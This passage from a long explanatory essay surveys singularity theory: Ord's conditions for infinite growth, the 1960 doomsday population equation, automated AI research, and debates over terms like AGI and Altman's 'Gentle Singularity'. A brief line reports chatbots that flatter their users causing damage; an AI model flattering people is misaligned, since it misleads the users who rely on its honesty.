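Ord also shows how r might be derived from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, which economists often use to study innovation. In this model, the speed of progress depends on the amount of research labour raised to a power λ (lambda) and on the existing level of technology raised to the power 1−β (beta). A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If AI systems do all the research, the level of technology,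 A, can measure how much research labour they get from a given amount of computing power. With computing power fixed, research labour rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. A then reaches infinity in finite time only if λ is larger than β. If λ were 0.3, for example, ten times as many researchers would produce only about twice as much progress, and β would have to be below 0.3 for A to reach infinity in finite time.

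In this version, A measures efficiency, so the model describes a growing number of equally clever researchers. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent.

### Dates from Kurzweil, Solomonoff and Moravec

An exponential curve such as 2^t eventually exceeds any given level but is finite at every date, whereas 1/(1−t) goes to infinity at t = 1. Kurzweil relied mainly on exponential curves. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the powers of technology as expanding "at an exponential pace". Walsh (2016) objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a technological singularity of this kind is not a mathematical one.

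In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the same book, Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge about computers and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. When he adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, he gets a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. He also works through equations with r above 1 and notes that they lead to a singularity, but he rejects them because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources". His date of 2045 is therefore not a prediction of when growth becomes infinite.

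Other writers took the infinite case seriously as a model. Chalmers's speed explosion, in which ever shorter doublings add up to four years, is the case r = 2 with a slower start. Ord uses the same series as a simplified version of a model from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff's own version also includes money. He counts the human computer scientists of the day as a research community of size 1, and a steady budget adds artificial ones. The price of computing halves every four years when the community has size 1, and proportionally faster as it grows. If one year's budget would buy the equivalent of all the human computer scientists at the starting price, the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

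Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point, and the assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting cheaper. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. To convey what that would mean, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year.

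In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the American roboticist Hans Moravec examined how strong the feedback between knowledge and computing power must be to produce a singularity. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. While people add knowledge at a steady rate, this gives Moore's law. Once computers do the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, it gives a singularity. Moravec suspected that this assumption was too generous, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he weakened it step by step. He found that growth is exponential if computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, but that a singularity still occurs if it rises with the square of knowledge. He found the cases in between too hard to analyse.

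### Faster than exponential without infinity

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, begins by distinguishing faster-than-exponential growth from a singularity. People who use the equation dA/dt = kA^r tend to treat the two as the same thing, because in that equation any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that they are different by allowing any relation between ability and the speed of progress. If the speed at level A is f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time for the climb. If the total is finite, there is a singularity; otherwise, A never reaches infinity, however steep the curve becomes.

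Ord's main example is dA/dt = A log A. Starting from 2.72, A is 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three. In the long run it grows far faster than any exponential, yet it is finite at every date. Research might follow such a curve if each of A researchers contributed in proportion to log A, because everyone learns a little from everyone else. Kurzweil had reached the same kind of equation by similar reasoning about computer networks. Ord admits that the range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time is very narrow, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push a real process out of it.

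The gap becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of the loop takes. In the equations so far, every tiny gain in ability feeds back at once. Ord compares real feedback to a microphone in front of a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI research, the length of a step, which Ord calls the generation time, may be months or years.

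Suppose each generation takes six months and the gain is the square of the current ability, which would cause a blow-up in the continuous equation. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five generations, or two and a half years. It is still finite, because it has grown in only five steps, each of them finite. The same holds at any later date and for any rule that gives finite gains. There is no singularity as long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, whether six months or six seconds.

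Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the time each generation takes must shrink so fast that infinitely many of these times add up to a finite total, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about motion. Second, ability must grow without limit over those generations, which is easy to satisfy because adding the same amount each time is enough. Vinge had hinted at the first, harder condition in 1993, when he suggested that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

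The theorem is about infinity, not danger or even speed. In one of Ord's examples, which only just satisfies both conditions, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and the nth gain is 1/n. This process reaches a mathematical singularity, but only after about a hundred years, and after nearly a decade A has risen by only 10. The loop with six-month generations has no singularity, yet it would have changed the world long before then. Ord makes a similar point about much simpler cases. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

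Whether real generation times could shrink towards zero depends on engineering, so the theorem can't settle it. Developing a successor to the machines that now print the finest features on chips could take decades, while designing a better way to train a large model takes months. A model can rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord argues that the gains from rewriting a scaffold would soon run out if the model stayed the same, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. This seems right, and it weakens any case for a singularity that relies on this fast loop. The general claim that every important loop has a minimum length is a judgement, but a plausible one, since running experiments and building factories takes time.

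If the generation time has such a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, growth is exponential at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once research is fully automated and the generation time stops falling, growth may become exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling, which might be a limit of intelligence itself or might come much earlier, from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. The equations with a blow-up date could describe the second phase well but would fail before that date.

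Ord warns that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching a singularity. Ability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and continue in that pattern forever, though many people would think a singularity was approaching. Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether one is coming, because the conditions for a singularity depend on how growth continues at all higher levels of ability. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

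An infinity can also come from the choice of scale. Engineers often describe a machine by its average time between failures. If its success rate at one kind of task rises to exactly 100 percent, that time becomes infinite, though the machine has only stopped making mistakes at that kind of task. Ord thinks one widely used measure of AI progress has this weakness. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a system can complete, measured by the time a person would need. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system could still be much worse than people at learning from experience or at creative work.

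Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. If Ord is right, no laboratory is likely to produce one by that definition. An explosion in the looser sense, in which AI far surpasses human ability, remains possible.

### The population equation of 1960

One equation in which growth becomes infinite on a specific date has already been fully tested. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* whose title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. Their equation predicted that the human population would become infinite on that date.

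They reasoned that most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, and a larger population may therefore be better at overcoming the limits of nature. In that case the growth rate should rise with the number of people. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

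where N is the number of people and T is the number of years left until doomsday. In terms of dA/dt = kA^r, this is a curve with r very close to 2. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) calls the model exponential, but an exponential curve would have had no doomsday to predict.

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite either. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem, and the article ended with a call to lower the birth rate. But he and his coauthors seriously claimed that the curve was accurate. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and they gave their own date a margin of about five and a half years.

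The table compares the equation with rounded estimates of the real population at the start of each year.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Real population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the equation predicted the population well, and if anything its figures were too low. Stuart Umpleby's bibliography of the debate lists a 1975 article on whether doomsday was on target and a 1987 article subtitled "Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to the date, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts it behind from about 1993. The two accounts differ little, because the equation gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, which is close to the true figure. By 2020 the equation's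 figure was more than three times the actual population.

The equation's central assumption is that the growth rate keeps rising as the population grows. This became false long before the population total departed from the curve. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News quotes, the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the article. The total stayed close to the curve for another thirty years because so many people were already alive and because the curve had started a little low.

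The margin of five and a half years was also misleading. It measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation was right, but didn't account for the chance that the equation was wrong. Even within the same family of curves, other dates are possible. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model, notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well with a somewhat different exponent. The original paper reassured readers that it was extending the evidence by only 4 percent, which is true of the time scale from the year 0 to 1958, but it was also extending the population scale from three billion to infinity.

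Ord's generation time also helps explain why the curve had to fail. To stay on the curve in early 2025, the population would have had to double in less than a year. Every woman, whatever her age, would have needed to bear about two children in that year, and newborn children can't have children of their own for well over a decade. Because human generations have a minimum length, the population could never have followed the equation to the end, even with unlimited food and space. It left the curve much earlier because people chose to have fewer children, which the model did not account for. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

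Someone who fits a similar curve to a few years of AI progress faces all of these problems with less data. A good fit shows that progress sped up over those years, but it doesn't show why, and whether the speedup will continue depends on the cause.

### From a self-rewriting program to an AI laboratory

When Solomonoff wrote in 1985, people mostly pictured self-improvement as a single program improving itself. One of his future milestones was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and he knew of two failed attempts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko succeeded in several fields but couldn't come up with good rules of thumb for its own use. In 2016 Walsh still defined the singularity by a machine "able to redesign itself", and he observed that neural networks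 had not redesigned themselves; people had worked out every improvement to the learning methods.

A GPT-style model doesn't fit this picture well. Its abilities lie in its weights, not in lines of code that it could open and edit. The model can write a better training program, but it doesn't change until someone runs that program. Further training can adjust the existing weights, but building a much larger model takes a vast number of chips and often months of work.

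The self-improvement loop therefore involves a whole laboratory. Ord's early examples of AI helping with AI research are narrow. In 2016 researchers used a neural network to find better ways to train neural networks, and in 2022 another team used one to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. AISI reports that by late 2026, AI systems at the leading companies were writing and running code, repairing research software and carrying out experiments. In some projects they also proposed and tested their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

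Researchers' questions have changed accordingly. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improving AI as having moved from philosophical speculation to an active research priority. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) updates Good's question in its title. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The best answer is probably the whole laboratory, including its staff, models, chips and money, rather than a single program that rewrites itself overnight. Self-improvement is then a matter of degree, since a laboratory can hand over a tenth of its research to AI or nine tenths.

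Cunningham and colleagues model the self-improvement loop in two halves. People and AI systems together produce more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms, combined with computing power for training, produce more capable AI systems. The loop can break if another necessary input, such as people or computing power, is in short supply.

Computing power is the most obvious candidate. Researchers usually need to try an idea on a real model to find out whether it works. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many artificial researchers but the same chips, the researchers would have to queue to run experiments, and the extra ones would contribute little. In Jones's model this would appear as a low λ. The shortage doesn't impose a fixed limit, because a better researcher can get more out of each experiment by choosing it well or testing the idea on a smaller model first, but nobody knows how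 far that can go. Experiments also take time, and some must wait for the results of others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report from the research organisation Epoch AI whose title suggests that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research.

A lack of data may limit some abilities more than others. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Performance may level off on tasks where answers can't be scored reliably. A laboratory could then have an explosion in efficiency and still end up with a system that is worse than people at some kinds of work, unlike the self-rewriting program of earlier accounts, which was supposed to become better at everything.

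A second loop could loosen these limits. If AI makes the economy more productive, companies can spend the extra income on more chips and data collection, which support further AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model. The loop would probably be slower than one made only of software, because it depends on building power stations and factories and on selling products.

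The evidence for the first loop is still limited. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI systems change their own training data, instructions, tools or code. The experiments show that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but they do not yet show that self-improvement reliably speeds up. A system that judges its own changes may keep bad ones, so the process depends on good feedback and independent checks.

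Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if AI alone can keep it speeding up while human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs stay constant. A laboratory could in principle pass this test long before anything became infinite. The test is hard to apply because no leading laboratory holds its inputs constant. As long as companies keep buying more chips, part of each new model's advantage comes from those chips, and an outsider can't easily tell whether progress would keep accelerating without the extra chips.

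## The view that GPT-style models made the idea unnecessary

Some writers conclude that working language models made the idea of the singularity largely unnecessary. Between them they give four reasons. General ability arrived gradually, so people no longer had a single moment to wait for. Systems in daily use raised more immediate questions about work, misuse and regulation. Narrower terms, unlike "singularity", describe events that people can check for. For example, a laboratory does not need the word "singularity" to measure how much of its research AI systems do. The word also had religious and utopian associations that researchers and companies wanted to avoid.

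### General ability came by degrees

Twenty years ago, AI systems did single jobs such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that it had been useful in those days to have a vague word for something far more capable. She compares AGI to a cloud. From a distance, people can point to it and look in the right direction even if they disagree about where its centre is. But the best AI systems are now inside the cloud, and pointing no longer helps because they meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others.

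Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022. The first version of ChatGPT was below human level in most ways, but it was general in a way that no AI system had been before language models. Because AI abilities are uneven, systems can meet one definition of AGI many years before another. Toner points out that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

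Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, draw a stronger conclusion in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because an explosion is easy to observe, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI has no such clear sign of success and no such immediate effect. When OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use tools while it reasons, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement.

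Kapoor and Narayanan then imagine a much more competent version of o3. It would beat any human at chess by downloading a chess program, but it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers trained it again. By some definitions this system would be AGI, yet it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. They conclude that if a company announces it has built AGI, businesses and governments have no reason to act differently the next day.

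### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor had made their wider case in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the fullest statement of the view that people need not expect a discontinuity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, quotes the opening, in which they reject utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species". An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly described theirs as a welcome alternative to the belief that AGI is near and leads to a singularity beyond which everything is different.

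The two authors compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They call it "normal" because they expect these effects to come through a long chain of steps, as they did with other powerful general-purpose technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists four steps: researchers invent a method, such as a new way of training models; companies build products that use it; people and firms start using the products; and organisations, laws and habits change to support them. In slides about the paper, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, AI code editors are the product, and early adopters use these editors to make simple apps. The last step might be extreme personalisation of software.

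Each step has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on later steps. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread through society. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent; it was remarkable because it continued for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the economic effects of AI to take decades too, even if models keep improving quickly. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough. The real test of their thesis is therefore how quickly AI's effects arrive, not how good new models are.

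The same reasoning explains why Kapoor and Narayanan say little about recursive self-improvement. Many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. A system that planned experiments better than any medical researcher still couldn't do the researcher's whole job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which Kapoor and Narayanan think people should not and will not allow. They distinguish a system's capability, its capacity to solve given tasks, from its power, its capacity to change its surroundings, and they say that power depends on what people permit.

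They accept that they could be wrong and that self-improvement might lead to unbounded speedups in AI methods and some sudden effects, and they want early-warning systems for it. They also accept a limit to foresight. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile. For the same reason, they don't try to predict what comes after the advanced AI in their essay. This is a kind of prediction horizon, but it moves further away as people approach it and learn more, while Vinge's came from minds greater than the forecaster's.

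Critics dispute both the forecast and the word "normal". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's theses, including slow diffusion, strict speed limits and the claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Asterisk's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* addresses the source of the disagreement more directly. Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asks whether systems could instead learn in areas where data is easy to collect and apply the skill elsewhere. If they could, a system for booking travel would need little practice at booking travel, and one of the main speed limits would be weaker.

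In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but thinks AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where company heads could leave most big decisions to AI. Neither objection shows that the change will be sudden, but they do show that "gradual" and "normal" are separate claims, and that the evidence about slow diffusion supports only the first.

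### Nearer questions

Employers and legislators have little to do this year about a singularity that is decades away, but they may need to set rules now for the chatbots their staff or constituents already use. An opinion writer in the Taipei Times (2025) accepted that big changes were almost certainly coming, but thought that for most people calling them AGI was at best a distraction. A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, notes that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument allows for laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

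Some of these harms surprised the people following AI most closely. In their 2025 guide, Kapoor and Narayanan mention the popularity of AI companions and the damage done by chatbots that flatter their users. They add that many widely predicted dangers, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not happened. Neither the companions nor the flattery required AI to match or exceed human ability.

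An exchange in May 2026 shows that people can argue about AI policy without invoking the singularity. The American journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But he argued that AI's abilities emerge in ways its developers don't foresee, and that the resulting dangers in computer security and biology justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release.

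Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, replied that their arguments about jobs and misuse differ because an employer has to reorganise work before AI has much effect, while an attacker doesn't. The danger of misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They prefer strengthening defences across society to restricting companies, because restrictions also cut off legitimate users, and rival states can match the leading models within months. Both sides could make their whole case without deciding whether a singularity will ever happen.

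### Terms that people can test

People were looking for better words well before ChatGPT. According to METR's *AGI*, an early definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) appeared in 1997 in work on international security. It required systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of a book that his colleague, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had provisionally called "Real AI". Goertzel's loose definition, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, also required some self-understanding and autonomous self-control. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

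Later terms refer to other things. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of how the system works internally. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI". He defines it partly by abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult programs from scratch, and partly by what people must allow the system to do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this definition mixes capability with power. Amodei's phrase "the AI exponential" refers to a trend rather than a system or an event.

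| Term | What it picks out | How people could tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | A system at or near human parity | Depends on the definition |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes society as much as an industrial revolution | By its effects, mostly in hindsight |
| Powerful AI | A system with expert abilities in many fields and the means to act on them | By testing its abilities and looking at what people let it do |
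| The AI exponential | Rapid, continuing growth in AI ability | By measuring the trend, which has no arrival date |
| Superintelligence | A system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks | By comparing it with the best humans in many fields |
| Fully automated AI research | AI systems that do all the work of developing better AI | By checking who does the work in a laboratory |

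Kapoor and Narayanan explain why definitions of AGI are hard to test. Some people define it by its effects, as OpenAI's charter does, but these can't be tested in a laboratory because they also depend on how society uses the system. Others define it by whether a machine understands and reasons as people do, which researchers can't observe directly. Most use scores on standard tests, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

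Toner therefore asks people who expect a sudden change to name the event that would cause it. She suggests fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive and permanent job losses. She also suggests self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy or chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. People who only mean that AI still has far to go can say "superintelligence", which she considers vague but distant enough to be useful.

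A post on the LessWrong forum, *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, supports Toner, arguing that more specific terms make it easier to prove a theory wrong. Its author doubts that "superintelligence" will stay useful for long, because systems may soon reach that level in fields where a computer can check the answers. Some of Toner's replacements for "AGI" are not much easier to test. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and "as adaptable as humans" has the old problem of not specifying which humans or which tasks. Automated research and self-sufficiency are easier to test, because an observer can check whether people are still doing the work.

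The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* (2026) calls AGI a useful anchor even though its meaning has drifted. It cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who collected four of the most useful definitions and found that the AI of the time met none of them. His work suggests that people can keep using the term if they say which definition they mean, and the same approach could work for "singularity".

### Words that became an embarrassment

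People also avoided the word "singularity" because of the movement associated with it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how that movement fell out of fashion. Kurzweil had called the singularity humanity's "destiny" and described the spread of order through the universe as the purpose of technological change. When asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Many critics accused him of making a religious argument, and other writers who expected AI to transform the world began to avoid the movement's language.

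The term "AGI" had a similar problem. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark wrote that it felt like a shibboleth, a word people use to tell who belongs to their group. Bill Benzon, who quoted him on the blog New Savanna, thought the same was true of "the Singularity". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that enthusiasts and people who warn of human extinction both help sustain the idea of an AI with supreme abilities.

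Three years later some executives were dropping the term "AGI" as well. In the *Fortune* article *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, and later urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman considers the launch of GPT-5 in early August one of the main causes of the change, because many people had expected a breakthrough and saw only modest improvements.

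The companies also had commercial reasons to care about the term AGI. Goldman writes that under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a declaration by OpenAI's board that it had achieved AGI would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology. The newsletter writer natlikethat says in *Why there is no AGI* that the two companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. If so, this part of the agreement no longer depends on a term that nobody could define.

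Some people distrusted the change of language. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies were still explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that this was dangerous whatever people called it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused Altman of dropping the term to avoid regulation. Neither claim proves Altman's motive, but Adler's point holds whatever the motive was.

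### The same process under another name

*The Point of No Return* (2026), an anonymous article in JLW Newsletter, makes the same complaint about "singularity". It argues that Amodei avoids the word but still forecasts much of what singularity theorists predicted.

Automated AI research is the clearest example. Thompson reports that Clark puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent. That process is central to Good's 1965 argument. Clark had dismissed "AGI" as a shibboleth four years earlier, so people can distrust the vocabulary and still expect the process.

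Clark's forecast keeps Good's mechanism, in which machines develop better machines, but differs in two ways. It requires only systems that can develop better AI, whereas Good's machine had to surpass everyone at everything. It also leaves open whether an explosion would follow, which Good considered certain.

This answers the argument from religious associations, because embarrassment about a word is not evidence against the process it describes. But the old criticism then applies to the new terms too, since calling the result "transformative AI" doesn't fix the assumptions if they were faulty in 2005. Fisher and Severini argue that the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead, although many of those experts may have held the same assumptions. About 68 percent of the respondents came from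 conferences that the survey's creators had run.

The argument about testing also becomes much weaker. "Fully automated AI research" is easier to test because it isolates one step in Good's reasoning, so people who watch for it are examining his idea more carefully, not abandoning it. But seeing that step happen would not show that an intelligence explosion must follow, and it would be little evidence for or against Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable.

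The reply that Good's process now has a new name answers the argument that ability came by degrees, but only for some definitions of the singularity. Good's process doesn't need a visible moment at which machines become general, because a laboratory can hand over its research to them gradually while progress speeds up. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that AGI could arrive long before recursive self-improvement, or long after it. But if "singularity" means the moment machines reach human parity, the reply fails, because nobody can date that moment.

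The reply does not address the argument about nearer questions. Knowing that Good's idea is still viable does not help an employer choose software or a court deal with a deepfake. But that argument shows only that the singularity is a poor guide to most present decisions. A government can regulate deepfakes and also watch for automated AI research.

The reply also does not refute Kapoor and Narayanan. They claim that self-improvement would not overturn society quickly, because its effects would have to pass through products, firms and laws. They never claimed that people had stopped expecting it. Their argument is convincing for hospitals, but less so for an AI laboratory, which can start using its own tools the day it develops them. They expect delays even there, from the cost of computing, the need for real-world data and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. If those delays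 were short, AI could improve very fast inside a few companies while most workplaces changed slowly.

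## The view that the singularity is gradual and has begun

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society slowly, and they see little need for the idea of a singularity. The heads of several AI companies also expect daily life to change slowly, but they call this slow change the singularity and say it has begun or is about to begin. They treat it as a period people live through, like the Industrial Revolution, with no exact arrival date.

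Kurzweil's 2005 definition already described the singularity as a period, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes another line where he calls it an "epoch" that will transform everything from business models to death. He placed that period in the future, while the newer claim is that it has already begun.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

Sam Altman made the fullest case for this view in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), published on his blog on 10 June 2025. He begins: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He doesn't explain either term. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. This is a reasonable guess, since Altman writes a lot about self-improvement, but he never says this is what he means. Vinge had used the term for a limit on what people can foresee.

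Altman clearly places only a stage of research in the past. He thinks the scientific insights that led to GPT-4 and o3 were the least likely part of the work and will take the field very far. He claims that humanity is close to building superintelligence, not that it already exists. By Good's or Vinge's definition, the singularity would then still be in the future, so Altman must have a different definition in mind.

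He also writes that ChatGPT is, in some big sense, "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". His reason is that hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day, so a small improvement or fault has a very large effect. This is a claim about reach, and a national power grid is powerful in the same sense though nobody considers it intelligent.

Altman is more careful about self-improvement. He reports that some scientists say AI has made them two or three times more productive, and he expects AI researchers to use the same tools to find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware. He says progress would look very different if they could do ten years of research in one year or one month. He concedes that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Research problems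 may get harder faster than the tools get better, in which case the feedback loop might not develop into the full version, as the metaphor implies it will. Altman gives no reason to rule this out.

He describes two more loops. In the first, which he says is already under way, income from AI pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. The second was still a forecast in 2025. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres.

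Altman expects all this to feel fairly ordinary because people quickly get used to what they have. They marvel that a model can write a beautiful paragraph or make a medical diagnosis, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel or find cures. In the 2030s, he writes, people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear but thinks people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, and he adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake.

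Some of his forecasts are hard to reconcile with the title. He suggests people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Even so, he thinks living through such changes will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman supports this by saying that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is true of exponentials. If an ability doubles every year, the level five years ahead is always 32 times the present one, and the level five years back is about 3 percent of it, so people would have had the same view in 1990 and would have it again in 2060. But then, as with Kurzweil's 2045, nothing on the curve marks 2025 as special. A smooth curve has no horizon for anyone to be past, so Altman's main argument contradicts his opening announcement, which requires one.

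Altman never defines the singularity. After the title he uses the word only twice, once when describing how wonders become routine and once when saying that it happens "bit by bit". He says the good outcome depends on first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems reliably act on what humanity wants over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He closes by wishing that humanity will pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. The gentleness in the title is therefore partly a forecast about how people adapt and partly a hope about how well they will handle the dangers. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, calls the essay typical of Altman, who promotes AGI and argues that his company is close to it "while simultaneously downplaying its arrival".

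### Kurzweil's unchanged dates

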